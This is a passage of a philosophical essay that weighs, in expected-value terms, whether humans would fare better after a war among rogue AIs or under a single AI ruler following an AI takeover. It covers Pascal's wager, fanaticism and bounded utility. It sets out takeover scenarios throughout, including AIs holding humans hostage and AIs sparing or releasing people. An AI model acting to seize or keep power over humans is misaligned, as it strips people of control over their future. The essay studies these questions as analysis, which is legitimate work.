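### Where a number for recovery could come from

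Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the chance that people regain control after a war among AIs. The well-known estimates are of other risks. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That figure is not conditional on a takeover or a war. Many researchers quote a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them mean extinction while others include the loss of human control. An estimate that combines the two can't help anyone choose between extinction and loss of control.

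Estimates of human survival can't be used as estimates of recovery either. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied to Greenblatt that rogue superintelligence would ruin the future permanently and at best leave people living like zoo animals. Greenblatt also thinks survivors would be disempowered. Such survivors would depend on the AI that kept them for food, shelter and perhaps air, so a war that destroyed it could kill them instead of freeing them.

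Past cases could also help estimate the chance of recovery. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) estimates the share of species that die out when a newly capable species appears, using cases such as large animals lost after humans arrived and island birds wiped out by invasive mammals. The estimates range from 0 to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.69%. This is a rough starting point for extinction. A similar figure for recovery would require counting how often the displaced party regained control, and human conquests seem the closest match.

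Some conquered peoples regained control because their conquerors fought each other. Japan drove the Dutch out of Indonesia in 1942, and Indonesian leaders declared independence two days after Japan announced its surrender in 1945. But Indonesians had the same abilities as both occupiers, and other human states had defeated Japan. If the gap between AIs and people resembles the gap between people and large animals, we can learn little from cases like this about the odds of human recovery.

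The chance could still be an ordinary one if there are several routes to recovery. The AIs might wreck one another's data centres and power plants while people survived elsewhere. A losing AI might arm people as allies and then be unable to disarm them. Or the winner might break down or lose interest in Earth. If each of the three routes had an independent 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one working would be about 6%, slightly higher than the 1 in 20 in the first version of the running example.

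The routes are probably not independent, however, because one fact could rule out all of them. If there is a 90% chance that the AIs are too far ahead for any route to work, and the 2% figures apply only in the remaining cases, the total chance of recovery falls to about 0.6%, or 1 in 170.

The chance looks much smaller if one lists what recovery requires. Some people have to survive, the AIs have to destroy or exhaust one another so thoroughly that none can stop the survivors, and no successor AI can take power afterwards. The last condition may fail because the survivors would inherit the knowledge that produced the first AIs, and any group that rebuilt them would have an advantage over the others. If the chance that some people survive is 1 in 2, the chance that no AI remains strong enough to stop them is 1 in 100, and the chance of avoiding a successor is 1 in 50, the product is 1 in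 10,000, as in the second version of the example.

These factors are stipulations too, and multiplying them can make recovery look less likely than it is. Each factor has to be the chance of a step given that the earlier steps succeeded. A war that destroyed every strong AI would probably also destroy the factories needed to build another, so the last factor might be much higher than 1 in 50. A long enough list of obstacles can also make almost any outcome look impossible, even when each probability looks cautious.

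Reaching 10⁻³⁰ by this method would take thirty successive obstacles, each with a 1 in 10 chance of being overcome, or fifteen with a 1 in 100 chance. Someone could also arrive at a very low number by being certain that recovery is impossible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which people can never regain control once someone activates an unaligned superintelligence. Taken literally, this makes the chance zero, so the possibility of recovery gives no reason to prefer war, however valuable recovery would be.

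But few people should be completely certain of that doctrine. If someone is 99.99% sure of it and thinks that recovery after a war has a 1 in 100 chance if it is wrong, their overall chance of recovery is one in a million. For that chance to be as low as 10⁻³⁰, their doubt would have to be only one part in 10²⁸, even though the doctrine is about machines that nobody has built yet. The same doubt may also leave people some chance of recovery under a unified order, so it doesn't by itself establish how much a war would add.

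The chance of recovery after a long war is therefore probably well above 10⁻³⁰, and 1 in 10,000 seems easier to defend than 1 in 20. The 10⁻³⁰ figure is still useful for testing principles, but we know far too little to offer it as a forecast.

### Probabilities chosen to fit the payoff

When V is 10³⁵, the break-even chance is so low that almost any probability above zero favours war. Someone who hears how valuable recovery would be might say that its chance surely can't be less than 10⁻³⁰ and conclude that war has the higher expected value. But that number isn't based on anything known about AIs or wars. A sceptic can reply that a probability invented this way should shrink as the payoff grows, just as people should trust a mugger less when he promises more.

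Whether this reply succeeds depends on how fast the probability shrinks as the value of recovery grows. Suppose recovery could be worth 10 times as much as disempowered survival, or 100 times, or 1,000 times, and so on up to 10³⁵ times. If each value is a tenth as likely as the one before, the probabilities are 90%, 9%, 0.9% and so on. Each value then adds 9 to the expected value of recovery, since 10 × 0.9 and 100 × 0.09 both equal 9, so the 35 values together give 315. With the added extinction risk still at 0.25, the break-even chance is 0.25 divided by 314, or about 0.08%. Other rates of decline give very different answers.

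| Each tenfold more valuable future is | Expected value of recovery | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| half as likely | about 3.6 × 10²⁴ | about 7 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| a tenth as likely | 315 | about 1 in 1,250 |
| a hundredth as likely | 11 | 1 in 40 |

A 1 in 20 chance of recovery favours war at all three rates, and a 10⁻³⁰ chance does not favour it at any of them. A 1 in 10,000 chance favours war only if the probabilities halve. Scepticism can therefore reverse the verdict in that case, but only if belief in larger futures falls nearly as fast as their value rises, or faster.

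Belief in a larger human future probably shouldn't fall that fast. A mugger can promise any number he likes, but estimates of how many people could live if humanity spread through space depend on the number of stars and the energy they give off. If people could settle one galaxy, they could probably settle the next with the same methods, so a future a billion times larger need not be close to a billion times less likely.

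A fixed rule of this kind would also make people nearly immune to evidence. Someone following such a rule who gave the largest future a probability of 10⁻³⁵ would raise it to only 10⁻²⁹ after finding evidence a million times more likely if that future were achievable than if it were not.

The sceptic's reply also concerns the size of the recovered future, but the chance that people regain control at all depends on other things, such as the state of the AIs after the war. It is fair to ask anyone who estimates that chance to do so before they hear what recovery is worth. If they would have given the same number without knowing the payoff, the complaint that they invented it to fit the payoff fails.

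Suppose someone does this carefully and still gets 10⁻³⁰, perhaps because they are unusually confident that defeated people can never recover. Say they also give a 1% chance to a future worth 10³⁵, as in the hedged version of Bostrom's argument, for reasons unrelated to AI conflict. War still has the higher expected value, and scepticism about invented probabilities gives them no reason to reject it.

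## Tiny probabilities on both sides of the choice

The expected-value case for war depends heavily on the running example's simplifying assumption that people have no chance of recovery under a unified order. If they might also regain control there, recovery has to be more likely after a war than under the unified order for the case to hold.

### The sign of a small difference

In the running example, conflict has the higher expected value when the difference in r (the chance of recovery), multiplied by V − 1 (about 10³⁵), is greater than 0.25, the difference in e (the chance of extinction). If the chance of recovery is 10⁻²⁰ higher under conflict, the product is about 10¹⁵, which is four quadrillion times 0.25. If the chance is 10⁻²⁰ higher under the unified order instead, the product is about −10¹⁵, and conflict is worse by about the same margin.

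The 25 extra percentage points of extinction risk don't affect either result. They change the verdict only if conflict offers a higher chance of recovery than the unified order, but by less than the break-even chance of 2.5 × 10⁻³⁶. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 under conflict and 1 in 9,999 under the unified order, the unified order is better by about 10²⁷ units. Nobody can estimate either chance to within a factor of ten, so nobody can tell which is larger when they are this close.

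The case for war is weakest when it relies on a 10⁻³⁰ chance of human recovery. If the unified order had a one in a trillion chance per century of collapsing and leaving people in control, the total chance over the example's billion years would be about 1 in 100,000. To keep the total at 10⁻³⁰, the chance per century would have to be 10⁻³⁷. No one could be that confident in the stability of any government or machine.

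### Release, a good AI future and a fate worse than extinction

Recovery under a unified order is one of several remote possibilities that the example left out. AIs might also create a vast future that is valuable without human control, and a war might end in something far worse than extinction. Let a be the chance of the valuable AI future and A its value, and let h be the chance of the terrible outcome and H the amount of value it takes away. Conflict then has the higher expected value when

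(difference in r) × (V − 1) + (difference in a) × A − (difference in h) × H > difference in e,

where each difference is again the figure for conflict minus the figure for the unified order.

The first term now has to include the chance, q, that an AI ruler frees people. If freed people would have a future as valuable as the one they could have won in a war, the two options can be compared by their total chance of recovery. Under the unified order that chance is 0.75 × q, because a ruler can free only people who are still alive. A war may also end with an AI in charge, and that AI might free people too. If w is the chance that people win back control through the war itself, the total chance under conflict is w + (0.5 − w) × q. Conflict gives the higher chance only when w × (1 − q) is greater than 0.25 × q.

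| Chance of recovery through the war itself | Chance of release above which the unified order is better |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 2,500 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | about 4 × 10⁻³⁰ |

Suppose that w, the chance of recovery through war, is 1 in 10,000 and q, the chance of release, is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance of recovery is then 7.5 in 10,000 under the unified order and about 6 in 10,000 under conflict, so the unified order is better by about 1.5 × 10³¹ units. Extinction risk again has some effect on the comparison, because humans can be released only if they survive. If war raised that risk by 5 percentage points instead of 25, a 1 in 20 chance of recovery through war would justify it unless the chance of release was above 1 in 2.

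Sharing resources is a weaker form of release. Redwood Research's notes give a 30% chance of a strong motive to spare people, where "strong" means a weight of more than a thousandth. If AIs with such a motive gave people control of a thousandth of all resources, and value grew in proportion to resources, that 30% chance would be worth as much as a 3 in 10,000 chance of full release. This falls slightly short of what the unified order needs if the chance of recovery through war is 1 in 10,000, but is far more than enough if that chance is 10⁻³⁰.

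But an AI could want people to live without wanting them to own anything. A commenter on the notes imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills, gains 10 if it gives people a star, and gains 1,000 if it uses the star itself. This AI would delay its expansion to avoid killing 8 billion people, but it would never give them a star. If most merciful AIs are like this, the chance of release is much lower than the chance of mercy, though it could still easily be higher than 4 × 10⁻³⁰.

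The term for a valuable AI future doesn't depend on human survival. So far the example has included only the people who live under AI rule and left out anything else of value the AIs might do. That is awkward for anyone who relies on the estimate of 10⁵² lives, because most of those lives are digital. If the digital descendants of humans count, then minds that AIs create for their own purposes might count too, provided they are conscious and their lives go well.

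Suppose such a future would be worth 10³³ units, a hundredth as much as human recovery, and has a 1 in 10 chance under the unified order but only 1 in 20 under conflict, since warring AIs might ruin one another before leaving Earth. War then reduces expected value by 0.05 × 10³³, or 5 × 10³¹ units, which is five times the expected gain from an added 1 in 10,000 chance of recovery. However, the sign of this term is uncertain. Redwood Research expects a takeover to make the future much less good, and if the minds that AIs created mostly suffered, a war that prevented their creation would be a benefit.

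The third possibility, a fate worse than extinction, brings in negative fanaticism, the thesis that even a tiny risk can be worse than a certain loss if the disaster is bad enough. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, gives an example of giving something up to avoid a small risk. Kayla has a cough that is almost certainly an allergy, but she skips her mother's birthday in case she gives her grandfather COVID. Russell thinks it is natural, though not logically inevitable, to accept fanaticism about losses along with fanaticism about gains. If the great goods are huge numbers of happy people, then huge numbers of suffering people would be correspondingly bad.

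Resources that could support 10⁵² good lives could presumably support 10⁵² miserable ones, so H might be as large as V. If war adds a 10⁻³⁰ chance of recovery and a 10⁻²⁹ chance of those miserable lives, the chance of recovery adds 100,000 units and the risk subtracts a million, so the unified order has the higher expected value.

A war could plausibly create such a risk. Redwood Research mentions that an AI might harm people to carry out a threat, and that the result would probably be worse than death. A sole ruler would have no rivals on Earth to threaten. In a war, though, if one AI cared a little about humans, its enemies would have a reason to take them hostage, so the slight concern that might protect people under a sole ruler could endanger them. But if training had left a sole ruler with strange preferences about people, nobody could stop it from acting on them. Redwood Research considers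 this possible but unlikely, and thinks the resulting futures would probably be much less bad than deliberately maximised suffering.

A person who accepts fanaticism about both gains and losses can't settle the matter with either thesis alone, because one can justify the war and the other can rule it out. The answer depends on the sizes and probabilities of the possible gains and losses. Someone could accept only the thesis about gains, but they would need to explain why a tiny chance of 10⁵² happy lives can decide the choice while a tiny chance of 10⁵² miserable ones can't.

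### The many-gods objection

Yudkowsky's quick answer to Pascal's wager, that other gods might reward other things, is a version of a centuries-old objection. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as Pascal did. Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* explains why adding more religions isn't enough to help a non-believer, since each would still offer a chance of salvation that disbelief lacks. The objection must include a god who saves sceptics and annihilates believers. In an ambitious version, any nonzero chance that this god exists is enough, because it gives disbelief infinite expected value too.

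Duncan rejects the ambitious version using an example with two lottery tickets. An urn holds a million marbles, one of them white. One ticket wins if a black marble is drawn, and the other wins if the white marble is drawn. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have infinite expected value, but it would be foolish to be indifferent between them. Duncan therefore replaces infinity with an arbitrarily large finite number, so that the chance of winning affects a ticket's expected value.

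The comparison then has the same form as the choice about AI conflict. Belief has the higher expected value when it raises the chance of salvation, compared with disbelief, by more than a tiny fraction, which is the worldly loss from belief divided by the value of salvation. The corresponding fraction in the AI case is the break-even chance. Both fractions are so close to zero that the option with the higher chance of salvation or human recovery almost always has the higher expected value.

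Duncan's modest version of the objection is that nobody can know this sign. He thinks scripture gives a little support to a god who favours Christians. But Pascal's argument is for people who lack sufficient evidence of God, and in that case a god who rewarded people for respecting the evidence would be slightly less unjust than one who punished them for it. Duncan gives both gods a probability of at most a small fraction of 1%. He doubts that anyone can weigh scripture against moral argument finely enough to say which god is more likely, so he concludes that the wager gives no determinate answer.

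The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* point out that the rival possibilities can include any source of infinite reward, not just gods. Even a machine that gave people supreme pleasure whatever they believed would count. The notes also mention a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him. A valuable AI future is like the pleasure machine because it would add value whether or not people regained control. A war that people welcomed in the hope of freedom, but that ended in endless torment, would be like the perverse master.

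### Do the tiny probabilities cancel?

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, defend a version of the objection that would leave expected value theory intact. In their continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, a stranger points out that Pascal has considered only what might happen if he pays. Someone else with magic powers might reward him for refusing. The mugger made one remote possibility vivid, and Pascal overlooked those on the other side. Once he notices them, he has no reason to think that the possibilities on either side are worth more, so he can ignore both.

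This diagnosis fits how people usually present the choice about AI conflict. The question mentions recovery after a war, while release by a unified AI comes to mind less easily. But Hiller and Hasan argue that small probabilities cancel only for possibilities that would overturn our understanding of how the world works. Pascal still steps away from the mugger, because being close to him raises the chance of a blow to the head and no similar chance offsets it. Hiller and Hasan also allow that if the two sides didn't balance, Pascal should perhaps accept the offer.

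The chance of recovery after a war depends on how badly the AIs damage each other, while the chance of release by a ruler depends on what the winner wants. Evidence could bear on either, so the two chances are not interchangeable. They are also extremely unlikely to cancel exactly. If the chance of recovery were 1 in 10,000 under conflict, the chance under a single ruler would have to match it to about 35 decimal places before the extinction risk could affect the choice.

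A fanatic can therefore reply that people should make their best estimates and follow them. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, argue that the difference between a 0.1 and a 0.9 chance should matter more when the reward is infinite than when it is ordinary, since the stakes are higher. By the same reasoning, if the evidence makes recovery slightly more likely after a war, the size of the reward is a reason to take that small difference seriously.

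Expected value theory would recommend war even on very unreliable evidence. Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) also continues Bostrom's story, with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. Suppose someone calculates that war raises the chance of recovery by 10⁻²⁰, but thinks such calculations get the direction wrong 49% of the time, in which case war lowers the chance by the same amount. The expected advantage is then 2% of the original figure. War is still better by about 2 × 10¹³ units, even though it adds a one-in-four chance that everyone dies.

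Anyone who accepts this reply must also accept it when it goes against them. If a new argument moved the figure from 49% to 51%, they would have to switch to the unified order with equal conviction. Their preference would depend on small changes in their opinion about the motives of future AI systems.

### Chances that nobody can estimate

The reply assumes that people's best estimates are precise enough to be positive or negative. Hájek and Jackson ask how likely it is that your neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry. Few people could give a number like 0.6432, and many couldn't say whether the chance is above or below one half. Some philosophers think that even a perfectly rational person may respond to poor evidence with a range of probabilities.

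Suppose the evidence only narrows the chance of recovery to between 10⁻³⁰ and 1 in 20 under conflict, and to between 10⁻²⁵ and 1 in 100 under the unified order. If the two chances can vary independently, the chance under conflict minus the chance under the unified order could be anywhere from about −0.01 to 0.05. War could then be anywhere from about 10³³ units worse than the unified order to 5 × 10³³ units better.

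What a person should do then depends on the rule for choosing between options with ranges of estimates. A permissive rule allows any option that comes out best on at least one estimate in the range, so people may choose either war or the unified order. Under a cautious rule, they choose the option with the higher expected value at the bottom of its range. That value is about 100,000 for war and about 10¹⁰ for the unified order, so the rule selects the unified order. If the two lower limits on probability were swapped, it would select war. Nobody has good grounds for setting one limit at 10⁻²⁵ and the other at 10⁻³⁰, so the cautious rule makes the choice depend on the numbers people know least about.

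Hájek has argued that Pascal's wager fails if the range of probabilities for God's existence includes zero. Defenders usually answer that a rational person gives zero probability only to impossibilities. Human recovery after a war seems possible, so the range for it shouldn't include zero either. But the comparison here depends on the difference between the chance of recovery with a war and the chance without one, and no such principle prevents that difference from being zero or negative.

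Hájek and Jackson also consider undefined probabilities. If there is no fact about how likely recovery is under one of the options, that option has no expected value to compare with the other's. In the AI case, this would block the argument for war completely. But that seems too strong, because we know something about wars, machines and human survival. It would be odd to say that recovery is no more likely after a war that destroys every AI's factories than after one that destroys none. A wide range of probabilities describes what we know better than an undefined probability does.

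Some arguments for war also hold when the probabilities are imprecise. Someone might have good reason to put the chance of recovery through the war at no less than 1 in 100 and the chance of release at no more than 1 in 1,000. War then offers the higher chance of recovery on every estimate, even after the loss of survivors. To justify preferring war, they would also have to show that the AIs' own future and the risk of a fate worse than extinction couldn't outweigh this advantage. That is difficult if they think either might matter as much as human recovery, because a difference of a few percentage points in either chance would outweigh it.

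When the ranges leave the question open, the extra 25 percentage points of extinction risk don't settle it under expected value theory. Subtracting 0.25 from a range that runs from −10³³ to 5 × 10³³ leaves it practically unchanged, with war still better on some estimates and worse on others. People who want the extinction risk to decide the question have to limit how much the astronomical possibilities count, which means giving up unlimited expected value.

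The objection therefore makes fanatical support for conflict unstable without refuting it. A tiny chance of recovery is not in itself a reason for war, because the unified order comes with tiny chances of its own. But this doesn't show that the unified order is better. A fanatic with sound evidence that war offered even a slightly higher chance of recovery, and no worse a balance of other remote possibilities, would still have to choose war. Nobody could have evidence that precise about a chance of 10⁻³⁰. Somebody might if the chance were 1 in 20, but preferring war at those odds doesn't require fanaticism.

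## Bounded utility and the ceiling on what recovery is worth

The extra risk of extinction hardly matters in the running example because the value of recovery is so large. Bounded utility limits how much that value can count. People with bounded utility still choose the prospect with the highest expected utility, but the utility of any outcome has a ceiling and perhaps a floor. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, calls bounded utility the orthodox view in decision theory but a troubling one in ethics.

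### A scale that keeps rising below a ceiling

A quantity can grow for ever without reaching a given number. One formula with this property sets the utility of an outcome worth x units of value at

1 − exp(−x/k),

where exp(−x/k) means 2.718 (the mathematical constant e) raised to the power −x/k, and k controls how soon the curve flattens. Extinction, with x = 0, has a utility of 0. An outcome worth k units has a utility of about 0.63, one worth 2k has 0.86 and one worth 5k has 0.993. On a graph, the curve leaves zero almost as a straight line, bends over around k, and then runs just below a height of 1, always getting closer. Extra value always adds something, but less and less.

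Multiplying every utility by 100 doesn't change how anyone ranks prospects. With that multiplier and k at about 99.5, disempowered survival has a utility of 1, as in the running example, and the ceiling is 100. Each further unit of value closes 1% of the remaining distance to the ceiling. A future worth 10 units has a utility of 9.6, one worth 100 has 63, and one worth 690 has 99.9. A future worth 10³⁵ units has a utility so close to 100 that showing the difference would take more than 10³² decimal places.

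Other curves approach the ceiling more slowly. The forum post *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* mentions the arctangent, a trigonometric function that also levels off. On an arctangent scale with the same ceiling and survival again at 1, a future has to be worth about 40,000 units to reach 99.9.

### Limited value or limited utility

A ceiling of 100 could mean that goodness itself is bounded, so no future can be more than 100 times as good as disempowered survival. It could also mean that goodness has no limit, but a rational person's willingness to take risks for it does. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) distinguish these claims in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Both claims lead to the same choice about war, but they have different consequences elsewhere.

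Suppose people have already recovered and learn that their future will contain 10²⁰ lives instead of 10⁵². If value has a ceiling of 100, the news is barely disappointing, since both futures are almost as good as any future could be. If only utility has a ceiling, the news is a catastrophe, because nearly everything good that could have happened won't. A person can believe the news is a catastrophe and still refuse to run much extra risk to get the larger future.

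A limit on value is easier to believe in for some goods than for others. Perhaps a person's ten-thousandth happy year adds less than the tenth. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that on the most natural reading of utilitarianism, improving a million lives is a million times as good as improving one, and that adding a concern for equality or the worst off does not create a limit. Someone who cares mainly about knowledge, art or the continuation of the human story might reply that a future of 10²⁰ lives would contain nearly all of these that a larger one could. That reply works only if the value of additional happy lives is also limited, because a single source of unlimited value is enough to make the total unlimited.

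The claim about utility avoids this difficulty by relying on caution. Ordinary caution isn't enough, since the square-root scale for lives saved also favours safe options but has no ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas say a ceiling requires extreme risk aversion. They add that Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a leading alternative to expected utility, represents attitudes to risk with a separate function, so even a very cautious person can have unlimited utilities. Anyone who accepts her theory and wants a ceiling would more naturally defend the claim about value.

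### The ceiling decides the case

With a ceiling of 100, recovery counts for 100 times as much as disempowered survival, however many lives it would bring. Conflict and the unified order are therefore equally good when the chance of recovery is 0.25 divided by 99, or about 1 in 400. The unified order still has an expected utility of 0.75. The expected utility of conflict is 5.45 if the chance of recovery is 1 in 20, but only about 0.51 if it is 1 in 10,000, and 0.50 if it is 10⁻³⁰.

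| Ceiling | Break-even chance | Preferred at 1 in 20 | Preferred at 1 in 10,000 | Preferred at 10⁻³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 36 | conflict | unified order | unified order |
| 100 | about 1 in 400 | conflict | unified order | unified order |
| 1 million | about 1 in 4 million | conflict | conflict | unified order |

Bostrom's and Newberry's estimates of the size of the future now give the same results, because both futures are so large that their utility is practically at the ceiling. The only disagreement about a 1 in 10,000 chance of recovery is whether the ceiling is above or below about 2,500.

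The chance that recovery leads to a good future at all matters more under a ceiling. Suppose recovered people have a 1% chance of a future worth 10³⁵ units and otherwise get one worth 10. On the unlimited scale, recovery is still worth 10³³ units. On the scale with a ceiling of 100, its expected utility drops to about 10.5, and the break-even chance rises to 1 in 38. Most of that utility comes from the 99% chance of the modest future.

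### What could justify a particular height

The strongest argument that utility must have some ceiling comes from the axioms behind expected utility theory. One of them, continuity, says that if one prospect is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the first and third must be worse than the second. Kosonen shows why unlimited utility breaks this rule. Without a ceiling, there could be a St Petersburg game whose prizes are in utility instead of money, with infinite expected utility. Even a one-in-a-googol chance of playing it, with extinction otherwise, then has infinite expected utility too. So every gamble between the game and extinction is better than certain survival, while continuity requires at least one to be worse.

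This argument needs a game with infinitely many possible prizes. Someone who thinks the axioms cover only prospects with finitely many outcomes, like the three in the running example, can satisfy them without a ceiling. The argument also doesn't establish how high the ceiling is. A ceiling of 10¹⁰⁰ satisfies continuity as well as a ceiling of 10 does, and would make war preferable even at a chance of 10⁻³⁰.

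The ceiling might come from physics, but if the accessible universe can support at most 10⁵² lives, that ceiling equals the value the example already gives to recovery, so it changes nothing. Kosonen makes the general point that a limit on how many people could exist technically avoids fanaticism but still permits choices that look fanatical.

A person could instead set the ceiling by asking what chance of the best imaginable recovery, with extinction otherwise, would be just enough to make them give up certain survival. If the answer is 1 in 100, their ceiling is 100. Decision theorists ordinarily measure utility this way, but a ceiling set like this can't explain why a chance of 1 in 10,000 is too small, because it only reflects the person's judgment that it is.

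Defenders can reply that a recorded preference still constrains other choices. Someone who settles on 100 has to accept the war at a chance of 1 in 300, even if it makes them uneasy, and refuse it at 1 in 500. They can also say that the ceiling has almost no effect on everyday decisions. On the curve above, k corresponds to about 10¹⁹ lives, so the curve is practically straight for choices that affect thousands or billions of people, and the person will choose whatever saves the most lives on average.

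A drawback of the second reply is that everyday decisions provide no evidence about where the ceiling is. Someone with a ceiling of 100 and someone with a ceiling of 1 million would agree about hospitals, road safety and ordinary disasters, and disagree only about stakes that nobody has ever faced.

Uncertainty about the height of the ceiling also causes a problem. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the ceiling is 100 and 1% sure that it is 10³⁵. If they give survival a utility of 1 on both scales and average, recovery is worth about 10³³, and war is again the better choice at a 10⁻³⁰ chance of recovery. If they instead give the best recovered future a utility of 100 on both scales, recovery averages about 101 times the value of survival, and the 1% doubt hardly matters. The example doesn't show which method is right.

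The second method doesn't work for a theory with no ceiling, which has no highest utility to set at 100. Beckstead and Thomas prove that if even one theory of value has unlimited utilities, anyone who combines it with others by expected utility, and respects the preferences that all the theories share, must have unlimited utilities too. One way to avoid this is to act on the theory one finds most likely to be true.

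### Timidity near the ceiling

Suppose a war would give people a 5% chance of a recovered future worth 690 units, which is 99.9 on the scale, and would otherwise end in extinction. The war's expected utility is 4.995. Another strategy would increase the size of the recovered future from about 7 × 10¹⁹ lives to 10⁵², but lower the chance of reaching it from 5% to 4.99%. Since no future can have a utility above 100, this strategy's expected utility is at most 4.99, and a person with this scale has to reject it. No improvement in the future, however large, could make up for losing more than 0.1% of the original chance. Refusing an arbitrarily large increase in a possible gain to avoid a tiny loss of probability is called timidity.

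Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to challenge the idea that it is reasonable to protect even a small part of the chance of something so good. The raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose the prize is changed so that, if the raffle succeeds, there is a 99% chance that it saves 10,000 people and a 1% chance that it saves 999. That is surely an improvement. After 1,000 changes of this kind, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who puts a ceiling on value has to say that at least one of these changes made things worse, although each multiplied the lives saved in the likelier case by ten and saved one fewer person in a case 99 times less likely.

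On the curve above, and with nothing else of value at stake, a person would welcome the first eighteen changes and refuse the nineteenth. By then the raffle could already save 10²¹ people. A defender can say that nobody has reliable intuitions about whether saving 10²² lives instead of 10²¹ is worth a little more risk. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar allowance for people who accept fanatical gambles, because payoffs this large are hard to comprehend, and it seems just as fair here.

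A ceiling also distorts choices that involve only ordinary probabilities. Kosonen describes a coin toss in which heads brings a large number of happy lives and tails gives one person a headache. In a second coin toss, heads brings far more happy lives and tails gives two people headaches. If the smaller number of lives is close enough to the ceiling, the first coin toss has higher expected utility.

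Suppose a headache is as bad as losing a hundred-millionth of a life. On the exponential curve, the person would rather have 10²¹ lives than 10⁵² on heads if that spared one person a headache on tails. On an arctangent curve, the same result appears only once the smaller future contains about 4 × 10⁴⁵ lives. A curve that approaches the ceiling more slowly is therefore a partial reply at best.

In *Summary*, a short account of Beckstead and Thomas's paper, Francis thinks timidity is tolerable when people decide about their own lives, since it isn't obvious that someone must accept a slightly higher risk of dying now to live ten times as long. Francis finds timidity much harder to accept when the decision is about saving other people, as it would be for anyone who could influence the AI conflict.

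The best reply from defenders of bounded utility is that the alternatives are also bad. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who avoids timidity must accept arbitrarily long odds for a large enough prize or deny that "better than" is transitive. With a few weak further assumptions, accepting such odds leads to what they call infinity obsession, in which any chance of an infinite good is better than the certainty of any finite good. They imagine descendants who are almost sure infinite value is impossible but spend nearly everything looking for it instead of building a utopia. If utility is capped at 100, a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite future has an expected utility of at most 0.0001.

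### Better for everyone and still rejected

Ex ante Pareto is the principle that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, then it is better overall. "Ex ante" refers to people's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. Kosonen argues that this principle conflicts with any view that adds up everyone's welfare and then applies a bounded scale to the total.

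The running example shows the conflict if we change the numbers. Imagine a fixed group of people whose lives would each be worth 0 if humanity died out, 1 under AI rule and 1,000 after recovery, perhaps because they would live a thousand times as long. War gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of recovery. Each person's expected welfare is then about 1.5 under war and 0.75 under the unified order, so if people care about their expected welfare, war is better for every one of them. But on the scale with a ceiling of 100, where survival for the whole group is worth 1, war has an expected utility of only about 0.6. The theory therefore ranks the unified order above war, although war is the better prospect for everyone.

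People may be cautious about their own lives as well. If each person's welfare followed the same curve as the total, everyone would prefer the unified order and the conflict would vanish. Kosonen shows that the conflict returns when people's fates differ. In a version with simple numbers, Alice can have a welfare of 10 for certain, or toss a coin and get 12 on heads and 9 on tails. The toss is better by her own curve, because heads adds 1.8 to her utility and tails subtracts 0.9. Her choice doesn't affect the many other people, whose welfare adds up to 200 on heads and 0 on tails.

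| | Total welfare on heads | Total welfare on tails | Expected social utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays safe | 210 | 10 | 48.7 |
| Alice takes the toss | 212 | 9 | 48.4 |

Playing safe is better overall, though it is worse for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else. If the coin lands heads, the others are so well off that the total is already close to the ceiling, and Alice's gain adds only 0.24. If it lands tails, her loss counts almost in full. On a bounded scale, the comparison between two options can therefore depend on lives that neither option affects, even on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

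Adjusting Alice's attitude to risk can't remove every such case. Kosonen considers a coin toss to gain or lose the same amount of welfare. If the toss were at least as good for the world as playing safe at every level of total welfare, each equal gain in welfare would add at least as much utility as the one before, and utility would grow without limit. If playing safe were at least as good at every level, utility would fall without limit as welfare fell. If utility has both a ceiling and a floor, the better option for the world must therefore depend on total welfare, while Alice's own ranking can stay the same.

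Defenders of bounded utility can reply that ignoring small probabilities also violates ex ante Pareto, as Kosonen notes, so the principle gives no reason to prefer that approach to a ceiling. They can also avoid the violation by ranking outcomes by average instead of total welfare, if each person's utility has a limit, because the average then has one too. But this can make it better to add miserable people to a population than to add a larger number of mildly happy ones, and it gives no weight to the size of the recovered future.

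Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe that person, so the principle gives inconsistent results unless something restricts the descriptions. If a war will spare one of two people, for instance, Alice may have an even chance of living, while "the one who will be spared" is certain to live. *Frege's puzzle and the ex ante Pareto principle* raises the same problem for choices that involve a fixed population. This might weaken some objections to a ceiling, but not the one in which a whole group shares a single fate, because war is then better for each person under any description.

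A more general reply starts from a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If every person's good and the overall good satisfy the axioms of expected utility, ex ante Pareto makes overall utility a weighted sum of individual utilities. Cibinel reports a similar result from weaker assumptions. Kosonen observes that if there could be any number of people, such a sum can grow without limit, which violates continuity. So critics of a ceiling can't keep all of Harsanyi's assumptions either. They can keep ex ante Pareto only by giving up continuity, at least for gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

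### The floor under terrible outcomes

If bad outcomes have a floor as well, the curve is a stretched S, flattening towards the floor as suffering grows and towards the ceiling as happiness grows. With the floor at −100 and the same rate of flattening, a future containing 1,000 units of misery has a utility of −99.996, and one containing 10³⁵ units has a utility of −100. The second future contains 10³² times as much suffering, but its utility is only 0.004 lower.

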